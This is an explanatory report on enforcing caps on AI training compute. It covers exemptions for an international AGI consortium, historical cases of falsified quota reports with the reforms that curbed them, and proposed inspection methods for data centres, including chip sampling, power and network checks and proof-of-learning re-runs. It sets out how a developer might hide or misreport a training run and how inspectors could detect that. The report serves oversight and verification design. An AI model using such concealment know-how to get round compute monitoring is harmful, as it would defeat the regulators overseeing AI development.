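In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop the most advanced AI on behalf of its member countries while everyone else stayed below a limit. ("AGI", or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

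Critics reply that exempting an international body defeats the purpose of the cap. If the cap exists because nobody knows how to control a more powerful model, a model trained by an international body is as dangerous as one trained by a company. Scher and colleagues include "regulators or an international standards body" among those who do not know how to make advanced AI safe. But if training above the cap is safe, countries will ask why they may not do it themselves. An absolute ban is also easier to defend in public than a rule that something is too dangerous for everyone except one favoured group.

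Supporters of a consortium can answer that safety researchers need to study powerful models before anyone can safely lift the cap. Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and a permanent ban would leave the world unprepared if a secret project succeeded. One supervised project would also relieve companies and countries of the pressure to race one another.

Which side is right depends on the cap's purpose. A well-guarded consortium is compatible with a cap meant to slow a commercial race or keep dangerous models from criminals. If the cap is meant to prevent even one uncontrollable model, the critics have the better argument, because a consortium's good intentions do not make a model controllable. Researchers could do a good deal without the exemption, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues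 also suggest a different order, in which years of progress on safety come first and a cautious, globally monitored project is then one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

If governments create a consortium, its members will be tempted to pass off their own product development as shared research. Governments could limit this by requiring unanimous approval for each run, confining the work to one site, and barring members from commercial use of the resulting models.

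### A checklist for an exemption clause

- Exempt compute comes out of the total cap, so other users lose quota when exemptions grow and have a reason to object.
- The law fixes a maximum for each class of exemption, in FLOP or chip-hours, and the officials who grant exemptions cannot raise it.
- Every exemption expires after a year at most, and a renewal requires fresh evidence of need. The draft by Scher and colleagues has an even shorter limit for emergency changes to its thresholds, which lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approves them.
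- The regulator publishes who received each exemption, how much they requested, received and used, and the reasons. For secret military work it publishes at least the total.
- The body that decides is separate from the ministry that applicants lobby. Its members disclose their interests, and it follows written criteria that a court can review.

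## Collecting honest usage figures

A regulator can enforce a quota only if it knows how much each holder has used, and it usually gets that figure from the holder. AI developers already supply the training-compute figures on which the EU and Californian thresholds depend. Under a binding quota, they would gain by underreporting. Governments and companies have underreported under other quotas, in one case for about thirty years. Researchers have since tested several fixes for underreporting in randomised experiments, so the evidence on this part of enforcement is unusually good.

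### Soviet whaling

Members of the International Whaling Commission had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they killed. Until 1972 no outsider checked the reports. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed the true Soviet catch from industry reports that the government had kept secret until after the Cold War, and from interviews with former whalers and scientists. Soviet fleets killed more than half a million whales and left almost 180,000 of them out of their reports. Most of the missing whales came from the Antarctic:

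| Soviet Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The fleets reported more fin whales than they killed. The reason is unclear, but they may have needed extra legal whales on paper to account for the oil and meat from illegal ones.

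Soviet whaling crews cheated to meet production targets rather than for profit, which went to the state as owner of the ships. Crews that met their target earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary, and planners often set the next year's target at the level just achieved. State inspectors sailed with the fleets, but they worked for the same government that set the targets. In 1966, inspectors on one North Pacific fleet recorded that 4,391 of the 6,006 whales it caught were taken in violation of whaling rules. Two years later, the inspectors on that fleet tried fines and warnings, until officials in Moscow told them to help the captains meet the target.

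The false figures also misled the Commission when it set new rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

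Other members had good reason to suspect the reports. Their own catch per day of effort was falling, while the Soviet figures followed no pattern, and the scientists who analysed the stocks left out most of the Soviet data. Soviet fleets also returned two numbered tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, and reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. But the Commission had no procedure for one country to report another's violations, and Norway feared that an open accusation would make the Soviet Union leave the agreement. A compute treaty would need such a procedure from the start, because members would otherwise keep their suspicions to themselves.

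### International observers on the whaling ships

Norway proposed international observers in 1954. The Soviet Union delayed the plan by demanding a new division of the quota first, and at one point insisted that observers on its ships come from communist countries. Japan often helped delay it. The observers went aboard in 1972. In each of the four seasons before that, the three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic caught between 2,100 and 2,700 blue whale units, plus thousands of sperm whales, against a quota of less than 1,000 units.

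Large-scale illegal catches stopped when the observers arrived. The observers were probably a large part of the reason, because a secret Soviet report had predicted ten years earlier that international inspection would force the fleets to give up humpbacks altogether. The report also quoted a figure from a meeting in Moscow that 60% of the whales killed by Soviet fleets in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules. But the Commission introduced separate quotas for each species at almost the same time, and few humpbacks or blue whales were left to catch by then, so no one can say how much of the change came from the observers alone.

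Some cheating continued with observers aboard. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year. After a kill, the boats radioed the factory ship, and the crew distracted the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the carcass. *What's the catch?* adds that a single inspector could not be on deck 24 hours a day.

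The observers were also badly chosen. Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's ships while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Ivashchenko and Clapham found that some Japanese observers knew about the illegal catches and went along with them. The whaling case is more a warning against inspectors from a country that rents compute from the host than against American inspectors in a Chinese data centre, who would have every reason to look closely.

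The true catch figures survived because Soviet scientists needed them for research. Decades later, *Stretching the truth* compared one Soviet fleet's records of 23,938 sperm whales with the lengths Japan had reported from the same ocean, and concluded that the Japanese figures were false. An AI developer also needs accurate records of its computing to plan its work and pay its bills, so an honest set of figures will usually exist. A regulator should require developers to keep the raw records for many years and protect employees who hand them over.

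### Carlos Rafael's fish landings

Carlos Rafael owned one of the largest fishing fleets in the north-eastern United States, based in New Bedford, Massachusetts. American regulators set a separate quota for each fish stock in the region and check reported catches by comparing the captain's report of each trip with the report of the dealer who buys the fish. Rafael owned both the boats and a dealership, so he could make the two reports agree.

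From 2012 to January 2016 he misreported about 783,000 pounds (355 tonnes) of fish. His boats landed cod, sole and other species with tight quotas, and he reported much of the catch as haddock, which had a generous quota. He sold some of the fish to a New York buyer for cash.

Undercover tax agents, not the comparison of records, exposed him in 2015 by posing as criminals who wanted to buy his business. He asked for $175 million, far more than his tax filings could justify, and explained the difference by describing the false labels and showing them a private ledger of cash sales. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and went to prison.

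Two reports count as separate evidence only if different people control them. Some of the largest AI developers control more than one source of usage figures. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so a regulator that compared the training team's figures with the data-centre team's would be comparing two reports from one company. The regulator would do better to check them against the records of the factory that made the chips and the utility that supplied the electricity.

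### Imaginary trees in the Brazilian Amazon

A company can also falsify its figures before the activity starts. To log a piece of Amazon forest legally, a landowner hires a forest engineer to list the trees by species and size. The state then approves a volume for each species, and the logger receives credits that must accompany the timber to market. If the engineer invents trees, exaggerates their size or records a common species as a valuable one, the logger receives credits for timber that doesn't exist. Those credits can be used to make timber from a nature reserve or Indigenous land look legal.

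Pedro Brancalion and colleagues tested for this in *Fake Legal Logging in the Brazilian Amazon* (2018). They compared the volumes in logging permits from the eastern Amazon with the national forest inventory, which government surveyors had compiled for other purposes. The permits listed implausibly large volumes of the most valuable species, and visits to the forest confirmed fraud for ipê, the most expensive one.

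According to *Real-Time Wood Chemotyping Using a Low-Cost and Compact Mass Spectrometer*, Brazil's environmental agencies estimate that 30% to 50% of harvested timber comes from unauthorised or fraudulent sources, and tracking still relies largely on documents that sellers fill in themselves. *Illegal logging as a disincentive to the establishment of a sustainable forest* suggests a financial motive. In its simulation, the industry would earn $53.6 billion over a 30-year cycle with illegal logging, almost 19% more than the $45.1 billion it would earn without it. Both estimates cover all illegal logging, so neither shows how much of it depends on inflated inventories.

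The same fraud could occur if a regulator granted compute according to each developer's own project plan. A developer could request twice the compute its project needed and use the surplus for an undeclared run. Before granting the request, an examiner could compare it with the standard estimate for the planned model. After training, the examiner could check that the finished model matched the size and training data described in the plan.

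### Reforming the auditors in Gujarat

Many governments try to get honest figures by requiring companies to hire an outside auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this for heavily polluting factories since 1996. Its rules were strict on paper. The members of each audit team needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the team had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

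But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price many auditors could not have taken all the samples they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

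- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the two sets of readings agreed.

For each pollutant, the researchers calculated:

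score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged each auditor's scores. The more accurate half of the auditors then earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously clean result. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false pass, a drop of about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

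Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Repeat visits alone would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor the following year. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. The reform also did not solve the problem of missing audits, which about three in ten plants in each group failed to file. Gujarat adopted random assignment as its general rule in 2015.

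### Meters in Surat

Automatic meters remove the need to trust a visiting auditor, but they achieve nothing if regulators cannot legally act on the readings. Before the next Gujarat experiment, researchers tested meters in factory chimneys and found that the meters alone did not change pollution. Indian regulators could penalise a plant only by using a sample that an official had taken in person.

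Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, then tested a system in which the readings had consequences for the plants. They studied 318 coal-burning plants around Surat, all required to install meters that continuously recorded soot and dust. The regulator moved 162 of them, chosen at random, into a market where each plant needed a permit for every kilogram it emitted. The other 156 stayed under the old rules, with occasional visits and limits on the concentration of pollution.

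Plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time. Before the experiment, plants met the old limits 66% of the time, although the two figures measure compliance with different rules. The market plants also emitted 20% to 30% less than the comparison group. The effect of the meters is hard to separate from the effects of trading and of the fines, which the regulator took from a deposit. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading cut the cost of reaching the same level of emissions by 11%.

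The meters also helped the regulator set the cap. It began with 280 tonnes a month, assuming that every plant ran at full capacity and polluted up to the legal limit. After seeing real measurements, it judged this too generous and lowered the cap in steps to 170 tonnes. A government that based a compute cap on the theoretical speed of every chip would also set it too high, because real training runs fall well short of that speed. It should collect a year or so of measurements first, or keep the power to tighten the cap once it has them.

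Gujarat has since brought all the original plants into the pollution market and started a second one in Ahmedabad, according to The Week's *India's first pollution market cuts emissions by 30%, compliance costs by 11%* (2025).

### Automatic air monitors in Chinese cities

In China, the problem with air quality data lay with local officials. City governments ran the monitoring stations, and the central government judged city leaders partly on the results. In the 2010s, the central government replaced manual reporting with monitors that sent their readings to Beijing automatically. Cities switched on different days.

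Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu used those dates in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022) to compare reported levels of coarse particles at 654 stations just before and just after the switch. Real pollution should change little from one day to the next, so a sudden jump would suggest that earlier reporting had been false or poor. Reported pollution immediately rose 35% and stayed higher, while satellite measurements showed no similar jump. Some of the earlier underreporting may have been due to worse equipment rather than dishonesty, but either way residents had been getting figures that were much too low. After the switch, they searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

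### Missing data in American sulphur trading

Meters give a company a new way to hide its use, because it can switch them off at the right moment. The United States had to solve this problem in 1995, when it began to limit sulphur dioxide from power stations. Each station needed an allowance for every ton it emitted, and paid an automatic fine for any excess. A meter in the chimney recorded emissions every hour.

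If the meter fails, the regulator fills the gap with an estimate, which becomes more pessimistic as gaps become longer or more common:

| Share of hours with valid readings | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the readings before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the readings before and after | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
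| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | The most the unit could emit | The most the unit could emit |

Under this scale, an honest operator whose meter occasionally breaks down loses almost nothing, but one who switches the meter off when emissions are high soon has to buy allowances for pollution it never emitted. Testers also regularly measure the same chimney with separate equipment. If the station's meter reads consistently low, the operator must adjust its figures upwards, but it cannot adjust them downwards if the meter reads high.

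Power companies' reported emissions fell from almost 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. Instruments that the companies did not control recorded a large fall in the sulphate content of rain over the eastern states, which supports the reported trend.

Surat copied the use of pessimistic estimates, and plants in the market sent in their data more reliably than those outside it. Greenstone and colleagues did not use these figures in their analysis, because the estimates would have overstated pollution from the plants that reported least reliably. A compute regulator would likewise need a best estimate for its own statistics and a pessimistic one for deciding whether a company had kept to its quota.

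The sulphur rule is easy to adapt to compute. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in ten days. If the usage records for those days disappeared, the regulator could assume that the chips had been training at full speed and count 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP against the developer's quota. The developer would then have little reason to lose its records, however it had used the chips. This works only for chips that the regulator knows about, because it cannot assume the worst about chips it doesn't know exist. Similarly, meters on declared factories could not have revealed the undeclared production of banned refrigerants in China.

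### Cameras on British Columbia's fishing boats

Groundfish boats in British Columbia that fish with hooks or traps have worked under a cheaper system of checks since 2006. Each boat carries cameras or a human observer on every trip, and the skipper records the catch in a logbook. After the trip, a reviewer watches the video of about 10% of the hauls, chosen at random, and counts the fish. If the counts match the logbook closely enough, the skipper's figures become the official record. If they don't, the reviewer may watch the rest of the video at the skipper's expense. Monitors on the dock separately record every landing.

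The skipper does not know in advance which hauls the reviewer will pick. Suppose a boat makes 40 hauls and the skipper hides fish on ten of them. The reviewer watches four. The chance that all four are honest is:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.30

The reviewer therefore has a 70% chance of finding at least one false entry. If the skipper cheats on a single haul, the chance falls to 10%. Random sampling is much more likely to catch people who cheat often than those who cheat once.

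This is a serious limitation for a compute cap meant to prevent even one dangerous model, because a developer might file honest reports for years and falsify only the one covering that model. Sampling can save money on routine inference, but a regulator should check every large training run, and it could afford to because there are only a few each year.

### Who measures, and what the figure is compared with

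The systems differ in who took the measurement, who paid for it and what the regulator could compare it with:

| System | Who measured | Who chose or paid the measurer | Separate evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling before 1972 | Crews and state inspectors | The Soviet state | None that the Commission used |
| Rafael's landings | Captains and a dealer | Rafael | None for most trips |
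| Amazon logging | Forest engineers | The landowner | A national inventory, which researchers used later |
| Gujarat after the reform | Auditors | Assigned at random and paid from a pool | Repeat readings |
| American sulphur trading | Meters | The power company | Tests with other equipment |
| British Columbia | Skippers | The skippers themselves | Video and dockside records |

The arrangements that failed let the regulated party control the measurement and gave the regulator no other source to check it against. The ones that worked all had a second source. Good separate evidence can make up for a self-interested measurer, so some of these arrangements worked even though the regulated party did the measuring. American power companies bought and ran their own meters, and Canadian skippers still fill in their own logbooks. Paying the measurer independently seems to matter most when the measurer,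 like an auditor, has to exercise judgement or can skip the work unseen.

It must also be hard to falsify the second source together with the first. Electricity records are useful for checking compute use because the utility keeps them for billing and gains nothing by helping a developer hide a training run. Chip factories' sales records have a similar advantage. Methods of measuring a training run inside a data centre could provide a third source, if they prove reliable.

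### Tampered monitors

People still find ways to interfere with automatic monitors. When automation stopped officials in two Chinese cities from rewriting air pollution figures, they changed the air that the monitors sampled. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into a station's air intakes so that it sampled cleaner air. In Linfen, officials interfered with six stations about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018. Courts sent the people responsible in both cities to prison.

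Regulated parties may also comply only while someone is measuring. Many American air monitors used to run only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite readings from days when the monitors were on with those from days when they were off, and found that the air was slightly dirtier on the off days. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Researchers in West Virginia began to expose the fraud when they measured exhaust on the road instead of in a laboratory.

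AI developers write software for a living and could tamper with a usage log more skilfully than the officials in Xi'an who stuffed gauze into air-quality monitors. The log should therefore leave the developer's control as soon as the computer creates it, just as the Chinese monitors now send their readings directly to Beijing. Inspectors should also arrive unannounced and compare the log with something that software cannot change, such as the building's heat and power draw.

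### The cost of measurement

Measuring honestly costs more than buying a false certificate. Gujarat's reformed audits cost almost twice what plants had been paying. Even so, Greenstone and colleagues estimate that expanding Surat's market would bring health benefits worth at least 25 times its costs, including setup. No one has made a comparable estimate for compute, because people disagree widely about how much harm an uncontrolled model might do.

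The cost of inspection should be small relative to the size of the industry. If a regulator stationed 20 inspectors at each of ten developers, and each inspector cost $500,000 a year including secure equipment, the total would be $100 million a year. That is about 1% of the $9 billion yearly rent in the earlier example of a 600,000-chip quota, so a modest levy on quota holders would cover it. Small companies would need a lighter system, because 20 inspectors would overwhelm a start-up with 50 employees.

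Developers may worry more about secrecy than about money. An inspector who sees how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. To check a usage quota, an inspector mostly needs to know how many chips ran, for how long and on what kind of work. Inspectors could leave the model and its training data alone unless the figures did not match.

### California's rules for AI auditors

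California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems. SB 813 creates a state designation, independent verification organisation, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A California State Assembly analysis describes these organisations as "effectively super-auditors". By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for the designation, and procedures for suspending or removing auditors who misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

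The other law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will open a public register by January 2029, and from then on anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with the state's AI rules must be registered. The public will be able to report misconduct, and audit firms may not punish whistleblowers. In 2025 the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

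These laws look much like Gujarat's rules before the reform. Gujarat also certified its auditors, required qualifications and could strike off those who cheated, but 29% of the readings were still false passes. SB 813 lets a developer pay its own assessor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But the law also lets the developer choose a different assessor next time, so an assessor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

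AB 1405's rules on auditors changing jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit, and contains a general rule against relationships that would impair their independence. An auditor can therefore finish a favourable report and apply for a job with the company the following week, unless the state interprets the general rule strictly.

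For now a lenient audit would do limited damage, because SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor. It does give developers a reason to hire one, because if someone sues over harm caused by a model, a court may take into account that the developer passed an audit, though the audit does not settle the case. The November review of California's AI laws recommended compulsory independent testing. If the legislature follows that advice, developers will have to buy audits, as Gujarat's factories did, and who picks the auditor will matter much more.

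The agency could still add the missing parts when it writes the criteria. It could have a second team repeat a fifth of each auditor's work and consider the results when deciding whether to renew a designation. Random assignment and a central fund would probably need a new law, because SB 813 expressly allows the developer to pay.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI developers. But the Business Software Alliance, an industry trade association, told legislators in 2025 that AI audits are expensive and the field is still developing, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis.

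### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers for catastrophic risk, but it would set weaker requirements for auditors than California does. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill, does set requirements for evaluators.

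Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His prediction fits Gujarat's market, where plants could buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the samples. Gujarat's auditors at least had to hold a state certificate, which Anthropic's draft would not require.

The draft contained some safeguards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. As in California, developers could pay evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on third-party evaluation. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws and suggested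 that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

Gujarat's full remedy would suit audits of compute better than audits of safety. If an auditor reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second team finds 1.2 × 10^25, the error is measurable and the regulator can cut the auditor's fee accordingly. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a difference between their reports is much weaker evidence of a bad audit. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its trial, but far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and many of those depend on AI companies for model access, funding or future work. Until more independent auditors exist, a regulator would probably get more honest figures by employing its own inspectors.

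## Checking compute use at declared data centres

An inspector employed by the regulator has no reason to please the company, but may still struggle to tell what the company's computers are doing. A permitted training run and a forbidden one can use the same chips and look identical to someone in the machine room. The runs differ in code, data and length, but companies guard their code and data closely.

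Shavit (2023) proposed a way round this problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and many later schemes build on it. Software on each chip would save traces of the chip's work, developers would keep records that explain the traces, and inspectors would compare the two on a random sample of chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add checks that do not depend on the chips' own software. They want inspectors at a declared site to confirm that the chips did the work the owner declared, and that this work accounts for all of the chips' time.

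### From the chip count to the power meter

The owner of a registered site with 10,000 H100s might declare one training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a thirty-day month and say that the chips otherwise served customers or sat idle.

The inspector begins by comparing the serial numbers of the chips in the racks with the register. This shows that the chips are there and that the owner has not secretly sold any. Baker and colleagues suggest adding two practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites: installing cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and visiting during construction to check that the building has no hidden rooms.

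The chip count limits how much computing the site can have done. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at 40% of full speed. The declared run therefore used about half of those chip-hours.

The next check uses the workload logs. Cloud companies already record which customer used which chips and for how long, because they bill for it, and Ansari rates these records as usable for regulation now. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose using information that cloud companies could realistically collect to detect customers who split or alter a job to avoid regulation. Suppose the log entries at our site add up to 5 million chip-hours, and the owner says the chips were idle for the other 2.2 million.

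Inspectors can check that statement against the power meter, since an idle chip draws far less power than a busy one. If the site drew close to its full 10 megawatts all month, the chips were not idle, and they could have done about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work in the missing hours.

Power readings are much less useful for identifying the kind of work. A climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Baker and colleagues propose placing sensors closer to the chips and comparing the readings with a model of the declared work. If a job ran more slowly or drew more power than the model predicted, the data centre may also have been running an undeclared job. But the inspector needs a good estimate of how fast the declared work should run, which is hard to make because honest training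 runs vary so much in efficiency.

Network traffic helps to distinguish training from other work. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, while chips that serve customers exchange much less. Ansari reports that software using network traffic, power and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it will flag 19 of them and 49 other jobs. An inspector could follow up all 68. A more serious problem is that nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

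Baker and colleagues go further and propose network taps, devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. The inspector could then check whether the traffic fits the declared job. The most informative connections run through proprietary parts beside the chips, so tapping them would require manufacturers to redesign those parts. The inspector also couldn't use encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key.

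### Training records and re-running part of the work

None of these measurements shows which model the chips were training. To identify the model, Shavit proposes saving copies of its parameters. During a large run, each chip holds some of these in memory. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would copy them to the owner's storage at random moments, on average once every ten days. It would also compute a hash of each copy, a short code that works as a fingerprint, and save the hash where the owner cannot change it.

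The developer keeps a separate transcript of each training run, which contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and full copies of the model saved at intervals. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the matching copy of the model and the transcript of the run it came from. The transcript shows how much compute the run used and what data went into it, so the inspector can apply whatever counting rule the law sets.

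The developer might hand over a false transcript. Repeating the entire run to test it would cost as much as the original, so the inspector picks a few pairs of saved copies, trains from the earlier copy on the recorded data, and checks the result against the later one:

distance between the recorded copy and the re-trained copy < agreed tolerance

Comparing re-run results with the originals requires a tolerance because even identical chips produce slightly different results. Re-running 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run would take 1,000 H100s about three days.

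Researchers first devised this test, called proof-of-learning, to settle disputes over who owns a model, and others have since found ways to fake the evidence. Shavit's version has to be harder to fool, because a developer hiding a forbidden run knows its true history and may be willing to spend more on the deception than the run itself cost. Shavit offers some partial defences:

- The developer registers a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the chips will record.
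- Every run starts from random numbers produced by an agreed method, which exposes anyone who reports one long run as several short ones.
- Inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

Registering the data in advance does not work well for reinforcement learning, because much of the training material does not exist yet. Shavit left this problem open. AI chips also run weather models and other scientific software, which inspectors cannot yet reliably tell from training. Until they can, Shavit would let owners exempt some of their chips from logging, and the inspector could vouch only for the rest.

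### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to open every server, because a large run leaves traces on thousands of chips and finding one is enough. The number to inspect each month is:

chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here p is the chance of detection that the regulator wants, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. The value of q is the share of chips that took part multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved at least one copy. If a chip saves one copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of having saved at least one after thirty days of use.

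At the site with 10,000 H100s, a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy at least 3,900 chips, so q is about 0.37. Inspecting six chips gives a 94% chance of finding evidence. But a copy saved before the run crossed the legal limit is not evidence of a breach, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. To catch smaller breaches, a regulator can use a lower q and inspect more chips.

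Shavit assumed a worldwide total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP with 90% probability would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The regulator needs more inspections as the number of chips grows, and fewer as the limit rises. Epoch AI has already counted some 20 million frontier chips, twice Shavit's figure. The regulator would need about 4,600 inspectors to catch runs of 10^24 FLOP among 20 million chips of the kind Shavit assumes. These estimates also assume that every chip has the logging firmware, which no chip on sale has today.

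### What inspectors could use today

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers: security features inside the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Each could in principle provide evidence on its own, so a violator would have to defeat several at once. The table combines their assessment with those of Ansari and Shavit.

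| Check | What it can establish | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Which chips are at the site | Usable now |
| Billing records and logs | Declared chip-hours for each user | In commercial use, but the owner keeps them |
| Site power meter | Roughly how busy the site was | Usable now for coarse checks |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Works with cooperative owners; untested against cheating |
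| Network taps and sensors on each server | Whether activity fits the declared work | Need development and mass production |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether the records match the model | Methods exist, but none is proven secure |
| Logs signed by the chip | What code and model the chip ran | Basic features exist; not secure against a government |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Can start with little preparation |

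Checks that rely on people are the easiest to start. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, and any of them might have noticed a secret training run. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see part of what their company has declared and regularly meet inspectors in person, so that it is hard for an employer to keep employees and inspectors apart. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over the work, because fewer people will have to keep a violation secret.

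Sources differ on how much inspectors can verify with these methods. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks the technical tools are not ready and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Both can be right, because an inspector can already measure roughly how much compute a cooperative company uses but cannot prove what a hostile government is doing with its compute.

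*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that the quicker measures might take about a year to put in place, and that sturdier features on the chips themselves might take two years. Very little money had gone into this work by 2025. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of hardware designs, and expected a further $2 million to $10 million. But some of the political groundwork has begun. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, set out several complementary approaches that the two governments could explore, and note that the tools vary in maturity.

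### Publishing how a company divides its compute

A company could start disclosing its compute use without new hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, describes a four-step scheme for doing this.

The company logs every workload in a database, recording the user, the time, the type of chip and the GPU-hours used (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips). For a research job, it also records the code and data, any further jobs the job started, and which AI agent launched it, if one did. For customer work, it also records whether the results will be used for training.

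The company converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI tools and human reviewers then decide which work counts as "capabilities" research, meaning anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Training stronger models, testing new algorithms and producing training data all count.

Every two weeks, say, the company would publish how it split its compute between capabilities research, other research, serving customers and safeguards, and how much sat idle. It would also explain its methods, estimate its error, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research.

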